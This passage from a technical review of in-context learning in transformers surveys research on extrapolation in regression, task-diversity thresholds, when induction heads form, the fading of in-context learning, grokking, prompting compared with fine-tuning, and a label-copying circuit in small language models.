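Most of these experiments test models on prompts similar to those in training. In *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024) tested models on much steeper lines than those in training. They trained models with 1 to 18 layers on functions $f(x) = ax+b$, drawing $a$, $b$ and $x$ from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. For the test, they raised the standard deviation of $a$ and $b$ to as much as 10 and kept the distribution of $x$ the same. Two examples determine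 a line exactly, so least squares makes no error at any scale.

The table gives the mean squared errors for some of their models. The width is the number of entries in each token's vector.

| Layers | Heads per layer | Width | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 5 | Standard deviation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 64 | 0.0 | 19.9 | 131.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 64 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 119.4 |
| 3 | 4 | 64 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 100.4 |
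| 6 | 4 | 64 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 87.9 |
| 12 | 8 | 256 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 73.5 |
| 18 | 8 | 256 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 64.6 |
| Always answering 0 | – | – | 2.2 | 52.2 | 199.3 |

Adding layers reduces the failure but doesn't eliminate it. At a standard deviation of 10, going from one to six layers at the same width cuts the error by a third, and going from 12 to 18 layers cuts it by 12%. The 18-layer model's error is still about a third of that of a model that always answers 0. Averaging the answers of the three nearest examples, a much cruder method, gives an error of only 4.0.

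Naim and colleagues noticed that a model's predictions level off near the largest values in its training data. When they trained on inputs and coefficients between −5 and 5, no target value could exceed 5 × 5 + 5 = 30, and the largest model's predictions for $f(x)=9x$ levelled off at about 30. When they trained on normally distributed numbers, predictions levelled off at about 12 for a six-layer model and about 13.7 for a wider 12-layer model.

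One layer of linear attention does not have this problem. Its output is proportional to the answers in the prompt, so multiplying all of them by ten also multiplies the prediction by ten. The theory of Zhang, Frei and Bartlett therefore implies that larger hidden weights do no harm. Standard transformers lack this robustness, and the one-layer softmax models in the table fail too, so depth is not the cause.

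Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, extended the tests to polynomials of degree one to six. They trained 12-layer models on coefficients between −1 and 1. For straight lines the error was 0.000009 on that range, 0.62 on a range three times as wide, and 27 on one ten times as wide. The other degrees followed a similar pattern. A two-layer model without feedforward blocks had errors of 0.83 and 39 on the two wider ranges, so the 12-layer model was only moderately better there.

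They also prove that depth alone can't solve the problem in a standard transformer. Just before the output, a normalisation step rescales the last vector to a limited length. For a vector with 256 entries, this length is at most 16, ignoring the learned scale and shift. If the output layer multiplies the vector by weights of length $r$, no prediction can exceed $16r$, however many layers the model has. The answers on a line have no such limit, so the model must be wrong once they exceed its limit. But that limit could be large, so the theorem doesn't rule out a deep model that is accurate over any particular finite range.

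Removing this limit did not help much. Naim and colleagues trained a new model without the final normalisation, and its errors on the two wider ranges were 0.63 and 36. When they multiplied all the answers in a prompt by the same factor, its predictions still grew too slowly. Attention in the first layer also narrows when the query lies far outside the training range. At nine times the range, a typical head effectively used fewer than two tokens. But models trained with flatter attention failed in the same way, so narrow attention cannot be the whole explanation.

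Widening the range of the training data made more difference than depth. A 12-layer model trained on inputs and coefficients between −5 and 5 had an error of 1.6 on the widest test range, compared with 27 for the original model. But its error on the original range was higher, at 0.01 compared with 0.000009.

Naim and his co-authors conclude from such failures that transformers do not run regression algorithms. But the results of Fu and colleagues are hard to dismiss, because successive layers kept pace with Newton's method even on inputs with very unequal variances. Both sets of results would make sense if the model multiplies accurately only when the numbers are similar in size to those seen in training. If so, the claim that deep models use a second-order method holds for prompts like those in training, and we should not expect it to hold for others.

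### What changes along with depth

Adding a layer adds parameters, and several of these experiments changed other things too. Akyürek and colleagues chose the best width and number of heads separately for each depth. This is a sensible way to find out how well a model of a given depth can do, but it doesn't isolate the effect of adding a layer to a fixed design. In the table of straight-line errors, the 12-layer model is also four times as wide as the six-layer model. Weight matrices grow with the square of the width, so the larger model's layers have about 32 times as many weights in total.

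Width can also hide the effect of depth. Fu and colleagues found that 12-layer models with one head per layer matched least squares on 20-dimensional inputs if the width was 32 or 64, but not if it was smaller. A researcher who compared depths only at a width of 16 might have concluded that extra layers are of little use. Raj and Reddy fixed the amount of information that attention could collect, but their deeper model still had more feedforward blocks. To compare depths fairly, researchers have to choose which of these quantities to hold constant, and they usually can't hold all of them constant.

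Training time causes a similar difficulty. Naim and colleagues trained every model for 500,000 steps, but a deeper model does more computation in each step, so the deeper models used more computation in total. Matching total computation would not make the comparison conclusive either, because a shallow model might just need longer training, as the two-layer models did on higher-order Markov processes.

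Chance may also account for some of the smaller differences. In the polynomial experiments, the five random seeds changed the test prompts but not the trained model, so the variation across seeds doesn't reflect how much the error would change if the researchers retrained the same architecture.

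## Memorisation, generalisation and sudden change during training

Most of the experiments so far compare models at the end of training, but small models also change markedly during training. They may learn in context only if the training data contain enough different tasks, and they may acquire this ability suddenly and later lose it. Some also start to generalise long after they have memorised their training examples. Each of these findings needs to be tested separately in deeper models and on natural text, because some may hold there and others may not.

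### How many tasks a model has to see

The theorems about linear attention assume a new hidden vector for every training prompt. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, instead drew a fixed set of $M$ hidden vectors before training and reused them. The number $M$ is the task diversity.

A model can then make good predictions in two ways. It can memorise the $M$ vectors and use the prompt only to work out which one applies. The best predictor of this kind is a weighted average of the stored vectors:

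$$\hat w = \frac{\sum_i e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\,w_i}{\sum_i e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}$$

Here $E_i$ is the sum of $w_i$'s squared errors on the examples in the prompt, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The model can instead use ridge regression, which needs no stored list and is best for new vectors.

Suppose the training data contains only the slopes 1 and 2.5, the noise variance is 0.25, and the prompt is again (1, 2), (2, 4). The squared errors sum to 5 for slope 1 and 1.25 for slope 2.5. The memorising predictor therefore puts more than 99.9% of the weight on 2.5 and predicts 7.5 for the query 3. Ridge regression gives a slope of 1.90 and predicts 5.7, which is much closer to the right answer of 6.

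Raventós and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on eight-dimensional inputs. With up to about 64 training tasks, it matched the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more training tasks, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss.

Training on more prompts from the same tasks showed where the threshold was. With fewer tasks than the threshold, the extra prompts made the model more like the memorising predictor, and with more tasks they made it more like ridge regression. The threshold was between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, compared with between 2,048 and 4,096 for a four-layer model with half the width. Adding only layers to the smaller model also raised its threshold, so the deeper model needed more tasks before it generalised.

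Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, calculate the threshold for one layer of linear attention. They let the input dimension $d$ and the number of tasks $k$ grow together. If prompts are long, training prompts are plentiful and the answers contain no noise, the error on new tasks exceeds the error on training tasks by

$$1 - \frac{k}{d}\;\;\text{if } k<d, \qquad 0\;\;\text{if } k>d$$

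With 50 tasks in 100 dimensions, the difference is half the variance of the answers. On average, the same share of a new hidden vector lies in directions the training tasks do not cover.

For eight dimensions, the formula suggests a threshold of about eight tasks, roughly 2,000 times lower than in the eight-layer transformer. A likely reason is that a single linear layer is bad at memorising. Its one matrix cannot reproduce the exponential weights in the memorising predictor, so it moves towards a general method even with only a few tasks. The two groups also define the threshold differently, and the theory strictly applies only to very large dimensions, but these differences probably do not explain such a large gap.

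The way the threshold grows with dimension carries over better. Lu and colleagues predict that the threshold is proportional to the dimension $d$. Raventós and colleagues found thresholds of roughly $2^{14}$, $2^{15}$ and $2^{16}$ tasks for 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, so the threshold doubled each time the dimension did. These are only three points, but the memorising predictor would need a number of tasks that grows exponentially with the dimension.

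Lu and colleagues also predict that the test error peaks when the number of training prompts is about $d^2$, roughly the number of parameters in their layer. The number of prompts at the peak also grew as $d^2$ in their softmax models, including one with two attention blocks and a feedforward block. For both quantities, the exponent is more likely to carry over to deeper models than the constant factor.

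A threshold can also depend on how different the training tasks are, rather than how many there are. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained models on tasks whose hidden vectors had length one and lay within an angle $\phi$ of a fixed direction. They tested the models on vectors pointing the opposite way. Models with two, three and ten layers all generalised to these vectors once $\phi$ reached about 120°. The threshold rose to about 135° when the answers were noisy.

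In this case, a number did hold across models of different depths. However, in ten dimensions, about 94% of all directions lie within 120° of any fixed direction, so the models had to extrapolate to only a small part of the task space.

### Four strategies in a two-layer model

Regression experiments show that a model has stopped memorising, but not which circuit has taken over. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, study a simpler task in which they can trace the circuits. Before training, they draw $K$ random first-order Markov chains with ten states each. A two-layer transformer with feedforward blocks reads a sequence from one of the chains and predicts the next state.

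The model uses four strategies, which Park and colleagues had already reported:

| Strategy | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Counting states | predicts each state according to how often it has occurred in the sequence |
| Counting transitions | predicts the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state |
| Recall from states | uses the state frequencies to identify a training chain, then recalls its probabilities |
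| Recall from transitions | uses pairs of neighbouring states to identify a training chain, then recalls its probabilities |

After the sequence A B A B A, for example, counting states gives B a probability of about 40%, while counting transitions makes B almost certain. Both kinds of recall need a shorter sequence than counting does, but they fail on chains not in the training set.

Every model starts by counting states. What happens next depends on the number of chains:

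- With fewer than about 94 chains, the model starts to recall from states and then gradually changes to recall from transitions.
- With between about 94 and 7,000 chains, it abruptly forms an induction head and counts transitions, but eventually it memorises the chains.
- With more than about 7,000 chains, it counts transitions and, as far as Gibson and colleagues can tell, never stops.

The lower threshold arises because the induction head and the memorising circuit compete during training. An induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while memorising takes longer with more chains. Whichever circuit first makes useful predictions gets more influence on the output and therefore more of the gradient, which slows the other circuit's development.

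Gibson and colleagues tested this by interfering with training. Slowing only the learning of attention to the previous state roughly doubled the threshold. Making memorisation easier, by giving the second feedforward block the identity of the chain that the sequence came from, raised the threshold tenfold. They also trained 64 models on the same 94 chains with different random seeds. Some formed an induction head early, and others had still not formed one after 50,000 steps.

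The upper threshold appears to reflect the model's capacity. The time between the formation of the induction head and the start of memorising grows as $(7000-K)^{-2}$, so it is nine times as long with 6,000 chains as with 4,000 and would become infinite at 7,000. Extrapolating from the share of chains that models memorise gives a lower limit of about 5,000. Both limits are estimates, since no finite experiment can show that a model will never memorise.

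### Why memorising takes two full layers

To recall from transitions, the model has to do four things in order. The first attention layer brings the previous state to each position. The first feedforward block turns each pair of states into a vector. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence to summarise the chain. The second feedforward block combines this summary with the current state to produce the next-state probabilities.

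The first feedforward block is necessary because averaging separate codes for the two states would lose the information about transitions. For example, a sequence that repeats A A B B and one that repeats A B A B both contain equal numbers of A and B, and so do their lists of previous states. Their averages differ only if the code represents the pair, such as with a separate entry for "A then A". Such a code is a nonlinear function of the two states.

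Gibson and colleagues used activation patching to check that the average identifies the chain. When they copied the average from a run on one chain into a run on another, the model's predictions followed the first chain. The average therefore acts much like the task vectors that researchers have extracted from language models.

An attention-only model can generalise on this task, because an induction head needs no feedforward blocks, but it lacks the circuit for recalling from transitions. A researcher who used only such models could not observe the two circuits competing. This is a stronger objection to leaving out feedforward blocks than the loss of accuracy seen in regression, because it affects which strategies the model can use.

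In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from the second feedforward block cut capacity tenfold, while adding one to the first block changed it little. The main limit on capacity therefore seems to be how well the model can turn a summary into the right probabilities. This would fit with Raventós and colleagues' finding that adding layers or width to their smaller model raised the threshold, since a larger model can memorise more tasks.

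Models memorise when trained on few tasks and generalise when trained on many, and this holds from one linear layer to eight softmax layers. The evidence for the memorising circuit and for the two causes of the thresholds, however, comes from two-layer models. The thresholds are even harder to apply to language because, as Raventós and colleagues point out, it is unclear how to divide a body of text into tasks and count them.

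### When induction heads form

Induction heads form abruptly in both small models and language models, which is one of the clearest similarities between them. The two heads in the circuit are of little use separately, so the loss is nearly flat at first.

Gibson and colleagues show that two weak statistical effects still push training in the right direction. In a random chain, the next state is slightly more likely than chance to equal the previous one, which rewards attention to the previous token. The states that often follow the current state also tend to come after stretches where the current state is slightly overrepresented, which rewards matching. In a sequence of length $N$, the first effect is of order $1/N$ and the second is of order $(\log N)/N$. Once both heads are selective enough, softmax magnifies the differences and the loss drops sharply.

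The number of training steps before the drop should then grow as $N/\log N$. Gibson and colleagues confirmed this in simplified models and in a two-layer transformer without the first feedforward block. With more sophisticated optimisers and position encodings, the theory no longer described the behaviour. This is a reason to doubt that the $N/\log N$ law would hold for language models, which are rarely trained with plain gradient descent.

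*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) derives a different law for prompts that list $N$ labelled items and then repeat one of the items. In the paper's two-layer attention-only model, three numbers are enough to describe how the induction head forms. The output weights develop first, then the matching in the second layer, and finally the attention to the previous token in the first layer.

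An untrained attention layer averages over the whole prompt, so the relevant pair contributes only about $1/N$ of its output. This averaging weakens the second layer's learning signal twice, so that layer's gradient is of order $1/N^2$ and the time to form an induction head grows as $N^2$.

The two laws both come from two-layer models, and their exponents probably differ because the tasks are different. With only ten states, a longer sequence contains more occurrences of the current state and therefore more evidence. In the task with items and labels, only one pair is relevant however long the prompt is.

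Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, measured the timing on natural text. They trained models with various batch sizes $B$ (the number of sequences in each update of the weights) and context sizes $C$ (the number of tokens in each sequence). The number of updates before induction heads form is approximately

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

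For 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens of text. The law and the two theories give very different answers for what happens when sequences become four times as long, from 256 to 1,024 tokens or item–label pairs:

| Work | Model | Change in the number of updates |
|---|---|---|
| Gibson and colleagues | two layers, Markov chains | 3.2 times as many |
| Muşat and colleagues | two layers, items with labels | 16 times as many |
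| Aoyama and colleagues | language models | 0.42 times as many |

The direction reverses in language models, where induction heads form after fewer updates when the context is longer, partly because longer sequences put more tokens into each update. Counted in tokens, induction heads do form later, after about 1.7 times as much text when the context is four times as long.

Aoyama and colleagues suggest that longer sequences put more tokens in each update, contain more repeated token pairs, and make the relevant pair harder to find. They think the first two effects dominate in language modelling, while the third is the main one in synthetic recall tasks. Their experiments suggest that the number of tokens per update has the most influence on when induction heads form. When they changed how often token pairs repeated without changing the batch or context size, the heads became stronger or weaker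 but formed at about the same time.

Repetition can matter more in other tasks. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) reports that repetition speeds up learning in a synthetic recall task. In the paper's deeper model, the first half of the copying circuit appears in layer 3 and the second half in layer 4, so the circuit still occupies two neighbouring layers when more are available.

The timing in language models hardly depends on model size. Aoyama and colleagues found that the same formula fits models ranging from two layers and 50 million parameters to 7 billion parameters, and that adding model size to the formula did not significantly improve its predictions. They trained the models with up to 350 million parameters and used existing checkpoints for the larger ones.

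A two-layer language model is therefore a good guide to when induction heads form in a deeper model trained on similar text with the same batch and context sizes. But the laws relating formation time to sequence length in synthetic tasks do not hold for text. The timing depends more on the training data than on the number of layers.

### In-context learning that fades

In-context learning can also disappear after it has emerged. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer models to label images of handwritten characters. Each prompt contains eight labelled images and a ninth without a label. Three of the eight show the same character as the ninth, so the model can copy their label. It can also memorise the labels, which is called in-weight learning, because each character keeps its label throughout training.

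To find out which strategy a model uses, Singh and colleagues gave the characters new labels, chosen at random for each prompt. Only in-context learning can do better than chance on this test. Accuracy rose and then fell, while the training loss continued to improve. Singh and colleagues trained most of their models for 50 million steps. Chan and colleagues, whose set-up they reused, had stopped after 500,000, before accuracy peaked.

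Depth had no consistent effect, and there is no sign that adding layers makes in-context learning last. An 18-layer model reached a lower peak accuracy than the 12-layer model, and accuracy declined at roughly similar rates in models of different depths. Each experiment used only two random seeds, so small differences between depths could be due to chance.

The two-layer models of Gibson and colleagues show the same sequence when the number of chains is between the two thresholds. So in-context learning fades in both two-layer and much deeper models on synthetic tasks, although different circuits may replace it.

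Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, predict this change without looking at the weights. They treat a model's output as a mixture of a memorising predictor, with weight $p$, and a generalising predictor, with weight $1-p$. After $N$ training steps, the weight is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}, \qquad \eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \log 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\big)$$

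Here $\Delta L$ is the amount by which memorising lowers the training loss. $K_M$ and $K_G$ measure the complexity of the memorising and generalising predictors by how far standard software can compress their code and data. The numbers $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fitted to the model's outputs.

Early in training, $N$ is small and the complexity term dominates. The memorising predictor has to store a list of tasks, so it is more complex and gets little weight. As training continues, its lower loss counts for more and the mixture shifts towards memorising. With more tasks, the list gets longer and memorising reduces the loss by less, so the shift comes later. When $\alpha$ is 0.5, doubling the complexity term and halving $\Delta L$ makes the shift come 16 times later.

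Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three numbers to checkpoints from 11 training runs and then predicted the outputs for other amounts of training and task diversity. In linear regression, the formula explained on average 97% of the variation in the outputs. It also did well on a classification task and on a task of estimating how often different states occur in a sequence.

This result is impressive for so few fitted numbers, but it describes behaviour and does not identify the circuits. The formula has no term for depth, so any effect of extra layers would have to appear in the fitted numbers. Wider feedforward blocks lowered the penalty for complexity and led to more memorising.

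Researchers disagree about whether models trained on very many tasks eventually drift towards memorising them. Wurgaft and colleagues observed a slow drift even when task diversity was high. Raventós and colleagues trained their four-layer model for two million steps and found that, above the threshold, it only got closer to ridge regression. The upper threshold of Gibson and colleagues could explain both results, since only a model below its capacity limit would drift. The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues also allows the shift to be delayed indefinitely if memorising no longer lowers the loss. In practice, a very slow drift is hard to distinguish from no drift.

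The training data can delay the fading of in-context learning or prevent it. Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning declined more slowly when the data contained more characters, and peaked later when a few characters were common and many were rare, as with words in a language. If the imbalance was too extreme, in-context learning never emerged. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that in-context learning persists if the query is an exact copy of one of the examples in the prompt, rather than just another member of the same class.

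Singh and colleagues replaced the images with token vectors from the LLaMA language models to make the inputs closer to language. In-context learning again faded whenever it emerged. But they arranged the tokens in small groups with fixed labels, so the task was still artificial. Text contains a huge number of rare words and facts, which should delay fading, and these experiments do not establish how long in-context learning would last in a model trained on text. In their image experiments, stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights, seemed to stop the decline.

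### Grokking and addition

In grokking, which is nearly the reverse of this fading, a model first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly. Researchers usually study it on small arithmetic tasks, where a model sees the same examples thousands of times. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists Nanda and colleagues' work on modular arithmetic among the studies that extended circuit analysis to language-type models.

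In modular addition, numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. Nanda and colleagues found that a one-layer transformer can learn to do this with angles. The model represents each number $a$ by the sine and cosine of an angle $\theta_a = 2\pi a/p$, where $p$ is the number at which counting starts again. It can then add two angles by multiplying and subtracting these values:

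$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

For 9 + 5, the angles are 270° and 150°. They add up to 420°, which is the same as 60°, the angle for 2. Each possible answer $c$ gets the score $\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c)$, which is 1 for the right answer and 0.87 for its neighbour 3. The model can increase this small difference by using several frequencies. If it also multiplies every angle by 5, the neighbour gets a second score of −0.87, which brings its total to 0, while the right answer's total is 2.

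Language models use a related method for ordinary addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, find that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a helix, a shape that combines circles with a straight line. They propose that the models add by rotating these representations, and support this by intervening on the internal vectors. The straight part matters because ordinary addition does not wrap around. A circle with a period of ten could give the last digit of 9 + 5, but it could not distinguish 14 from 4.

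*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) also reports periodic representations. It finds that feedforward blocks mainly estimate the size of the answer, using components of these representations that change slowly from one number to the next. Attention mainly works out details such as whether the answer is odd or even, using components that change quickly.

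When Zhou and colleagues trained models from scratch on addition, the models used only the slowly changing components and were less accurate. Giving such a model token vectors from a pretrained language model restored its accuracy. A small model trained only on the task being studied can therefore miss a method that language models use, even if its architecture can implement it.

Studies of addition show that the algorithm partly transfers to large models, which also use sines and cosines but combine them with information about the size of the numbers and spread the work across many components. The studies do not show that the course of training transfers, since a model can end up with the same algorithm without a long delay between memorising and generalising. Addition is also not in-context learning in the usual sense, because the model stores the method in its weights and the prompt supplies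 only the numbers.

*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) studies mixture-of-experts language models during training. Each layer of these models contains several feedforward blocks and sends each token through only some of them. The models saw most of their training text about once. After the training loss had levelled off, the routes that tokens took through the layers kept changing, from ones specific to individual examples to more regular ones that similar examples shared. This change happened at different times for different groups of data.

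The paper interprets the change as grokking. As in small models, generalisation improves after the training loss has stopped falling, but the conditions are very different. A model that sees a text once has much less opportunity to memorise it than one that sees it thousands of times. If performance on different groups of data improves abruptly at different times, the average can still improve smoothly, so a single loss curve for the whole model could hide the effect.

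## What pretrained language models compute from examples in the prompt

In pretrained language models, putting examples in the prompt has clearly different effects from fine-tuning on the same examples. This is evidence against one version of the gradient-descent account, but the theorems about one linear layer concern a different version. Tracing which attention heads produce an answer is a more direct test. Researchers have done this in three models for one simple labelling task, and found that attention heads look up the answer by matching the new sentence to the examples and copying the label of those that fit.

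### Prompts compared with fine-tuning

Von Oswald and colleagues proved by construction that some set of weights lets a transformer carry out gradient descent on a given task. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) argue in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that such evidence gives little support to the claim that every pretrained transformer learns from its prompt by gradient descent, whatever the task.

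They object to several assumptions in the earlier work. The small models train directly on prompts full of example pairs, whereas language models train on ordinary text. For token vectors as long as LLaMA-7B's, the construction would also require more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to be zero, and LLaMA's matrices are far less sparse. Finally, the construction needs one particular set of weights, but GPT-J's ability to learn in context stayed about the same during part of training while its weights kept changing.

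The objection about training data is the strongest of these. Sparsity depends on the coordinates used for the token vectors. If a researcher rotates all the vectors and adjusts the matrices to match, a linear attention layer computes the same function with hardly any zeros in its matrices. Many different sets of weights can therefore implement the same gradient step, so neither a lack of sparsity nor weights that keep changing rule it out.

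Shen and colleagues also compared sensitivity to the order of the examples. Gradient descent on a whole set of examples averages their gradients, so the order makes no difference, but order can matter when the examples are taken one at a time. Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (1, 4), the weight starts at 0 and the step size is 0.5. Averaging the gradients gives a weight of 1.5 in either order. Taking the examples one at a time gives 2.5 if (1, 4) comes last and 2 if (1, 2) does.

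When LLaMA-7B was given eight labelled news articles in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied more than they did after fine-tuning on the same articles, even with the two fine-tuning methods that can depend on order. This rules out exact gradient descent on the whole set, but not an approximate version. An early example in these models cannot attend to a later one, so any layer-by-layer procedure would depend somewhat on order.

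In their main comparison, Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B up to eight examples, either by putting them in the prompt or by fine-tuning the model on them for 200 passes. They compared accuracy and the ten most likely next tokens on four text classification datasets. Reordering the examples in the prompt changed the outputs less than switching from prompting to fine-tuning did.

Prompting was usually more accurate too. After fine-tuning on eight examples, the model labelled 42% of news articles and 49% of film reviews correctly. With 512 examples, these figures rose to 69% and 75%. Fine-tuning made 200 passes over the eight examples, whereas the one-layer theorems describe a single step. Training that long on so few examples risks overfitting, which may explain part of the gap between prompting and fine-tuning.

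### Which weights gradient descent would change

The best reply to Shen and colleagues is that fine-tuning changes the wrong weights. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers use "gradient descent" for two different things. One is fine-tuning, which changes the language model's own weights. In the regression theory, those weights stay fixed and gradient descent updates a small inner model that exists only in the activations. For the earlier prompt (1, 2), (2, 4), the inner model is a slope that moves from 0 to 2.

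Shen and colleagues partly anticipated this reply. They also fine-tuned only the value matrix of a single middle or deep layer, because von Oswald and colleagues had placed the inner model's starting weights in the value matrix, and they still found a gap. But this choice was an educated guess. They also trained the matrix on the language model's output loss, while an inner model could have a different loss and different inputs. They acknowledge that an exhaustive search for the inner model was computationally infeasible.

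Their results are therefore strong evidence that learning from a prompt is not equivalent to fine-tuning, but weak evidence about an inner model. The reply also makes the gradient-descent account harder to test, because supporting it would require identifying which internal vectors in a language model serve as inputs and answers, and which loss each layer reduces. Von Oswald and colleagues could do this for regression because they had designed the tokens.

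The main evidence that prompting resembles fine-tuning came from Dai and colleagues, who reported that fine-tuning and examples in the prompt shift a model's attention outputs in similar directions. Deutch and colleagues also show that the similarity measure was misleading, because it rescaled the vectors before subtracting the starting point. Two unrelated random shifts could score 0.25 on a scale where 1 means the same direction.

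On a corrected measure of similarity, a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters scored between 0.04 and 0.17 on five datasets, and an untrained one scored between 0.04 and 0.18. An untrained model cannot learn in context, so similarity at this level is not evidence of a learned algorithm. The results for changes in attention patterns were more mixed. The trained model scored 0.31 on one dataset, compared with 0.05 for the untrained one, but the two were about equal on some others.

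Deutch and colleagues identify a structural reason why fine-tuning and in-context learning should differ. In fine-tuning, the error at the output travels back through the whole model, so the change to layer 3 depends on layer 30. When a model reads a prompt, the output of layer 3 can depend only on the layers below it. They devised a version of fine-tuning in which each layer learns from its own prediction of the next token. This raised the average similarity of attention outputs from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low.

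### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer models show the same difference between prompting and fine-tuning. *IA2* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2025) compared the attention outputs of prompted and fine-tuned Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models with 16 to 36 layers. The prompted and fine-tuned outputs were fairly similar near the first and last layers but diverged in the middle ones.

The models' confidence also differed. Given four examples of film-review sentiment, Qwen3-4B was 85% accurate with the examples in the prompt and 65% accurate after fine-tuning on them. Its calibration error, the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was 0.13 with the examples in the prompt and 0.22 after fine-tuning.

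Mishra and colleagues then trained the weights to reproduce the activations the prompt caused, and fine-tuned the model afterwards. Accuracy on the same task rose to 90% and the calibration error fell to 0.06. A change of weights can evidently capture some of what the prompt does, but ordinary fine-tuning on the answers does not produce that change. Mishra and Khashabi also worked on the LLaMA comparison. The new tests again train the model's own weights, so they don't settle whether there is an inner model.

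Two papers extend Dherin and colleagues' identity, which expresses the effect of a prompt as a change to feedforward weights. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, prove versions for every token position and for later layers, and check them on linear regression. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, adapt the identity to the architectures of current language models, which often lack the bias vectors used in the original proof.

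They tested the result on Gemma 3 and Falcon models by removing the prompt and changing the weights in each layer to compensate. With 32-bit arithmetic, the altered Gemma model chose the same token as the original at every step. The result clearly carries over from one layer to a full language model, but it is an algebraic identity and applies even when the prompt contains no examples to learn from, as in a test prompt that asked for a weather forecast for Mars.

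Infinitely many other weight changes would give the same output, and Goldwaser and colleagues state that the equivalence does not imply that a transformer runs this learning algorithm. Researchers have to intervene on a model's components to find out which algorithm it runs.

### A circuit for labelling sentences

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies three base models with 28 to 36 layers: Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The models label sentences from two classes with arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar". They cannot know from training which label goes with which class, so they have to get this from the prompt.

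Suppose a prompt contains four examples and a new sentence, each followed by an arrow:

| Sentence | Label | Class that the model stores at the label | Same class as the new sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bread came out golden | foo | food | yes |
| A film I will never forget | bar | praise | no |
| This novel is a delight | bar | praise | no |
| He peeled the potatoes first | foo | food | yes |
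| The rice needs ten minutes | ? | – | – |

In Qwen3-4B, the answer "foo" comes about as follows:

1. Sixteen heads in layers 1 to 9 detect that "bar" and "foo" have each occurred before.
2. About 20 writer heads in layers 10 to 23 attend from each label back to its sentence and add the sentence's class to the label's residual stream. The first "foo" token then carries both "foo" and "food".
3. At the last arrow, two heads in layers 22 and 23 write the class of the new sentence, and others in layers 20 to 23 collect the signal that labels have repeated. This signal is the gate.
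4. About 90 reader heads in the upper layers compare the new sentence's class with the class at each label. They attend mostly to the two "foo" tokens and copy their identity.
5. Twenty-four brake heads in layers 22 to 34 lower the probability of the most recent label. Here that is "foo", so they work against the right answer, but they would help if a "bar" example had come last.
6. Heads and feedforward blocks in the last six layers turn much of what the readers copied into next-token probabilities.

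Parts of this circuit resemble parts of minimal models. The writers join each input to its answer, as the first layer did in von Oswald and colleagues' two-layer regression model. The readers work like induction heads but match a class instead of a single token.

### How the gate works

Softmax weights always add up to one, so a head with nothing to copy still has to attend somewhere. The readers then attend to the first token of the prompt, which is known as an attention sink. Let $N$ be the number of labels in the prompt, $n_m$ the number with the matching class, $L$ a reader's dot product with a matching label, and $L_0$ its dot product with the first token. If the dot product with the other labels is zero, the share of attention on matching labels is

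$$m = \frac{n_m e^{L}}{n_m e^{L} + (N-n_m) + r + e^{L_0}}$$

where $r$ is the contribution of all remaining tokens. In the prompt above, $N$ is 4 and $n_m$ is 2. Suppose $L$ is 2, $L_0$ is 3 and $r$ is negligible. The matching labels then get 40% of the attention. If the gate lowers $L_0$ to 0, they get 83%.

Gao and Gao added the gate signal to prompts in which no label repeated. In three strong readers, $L_0$ fell by 1.75, 3.25 and 3.65 relative to $L$, while a random signal of the same size changed it by at most 0.2. The gate would explain why Qwen3-4B needs repeated labels. Qwen3-4B gives the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60% to 80% with two, and 96% with six.

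Gao and Gao have only partly explained where the gate comes from and what it affects. Removing the sixteen repetition detectors erases about half the difference between prompts with and without repeated labels, and they do not know what produces the other half. Only a quarter to a third of the gate's effect on the answer passes through the 20 readers they tested.

### Paired prompts and random heads

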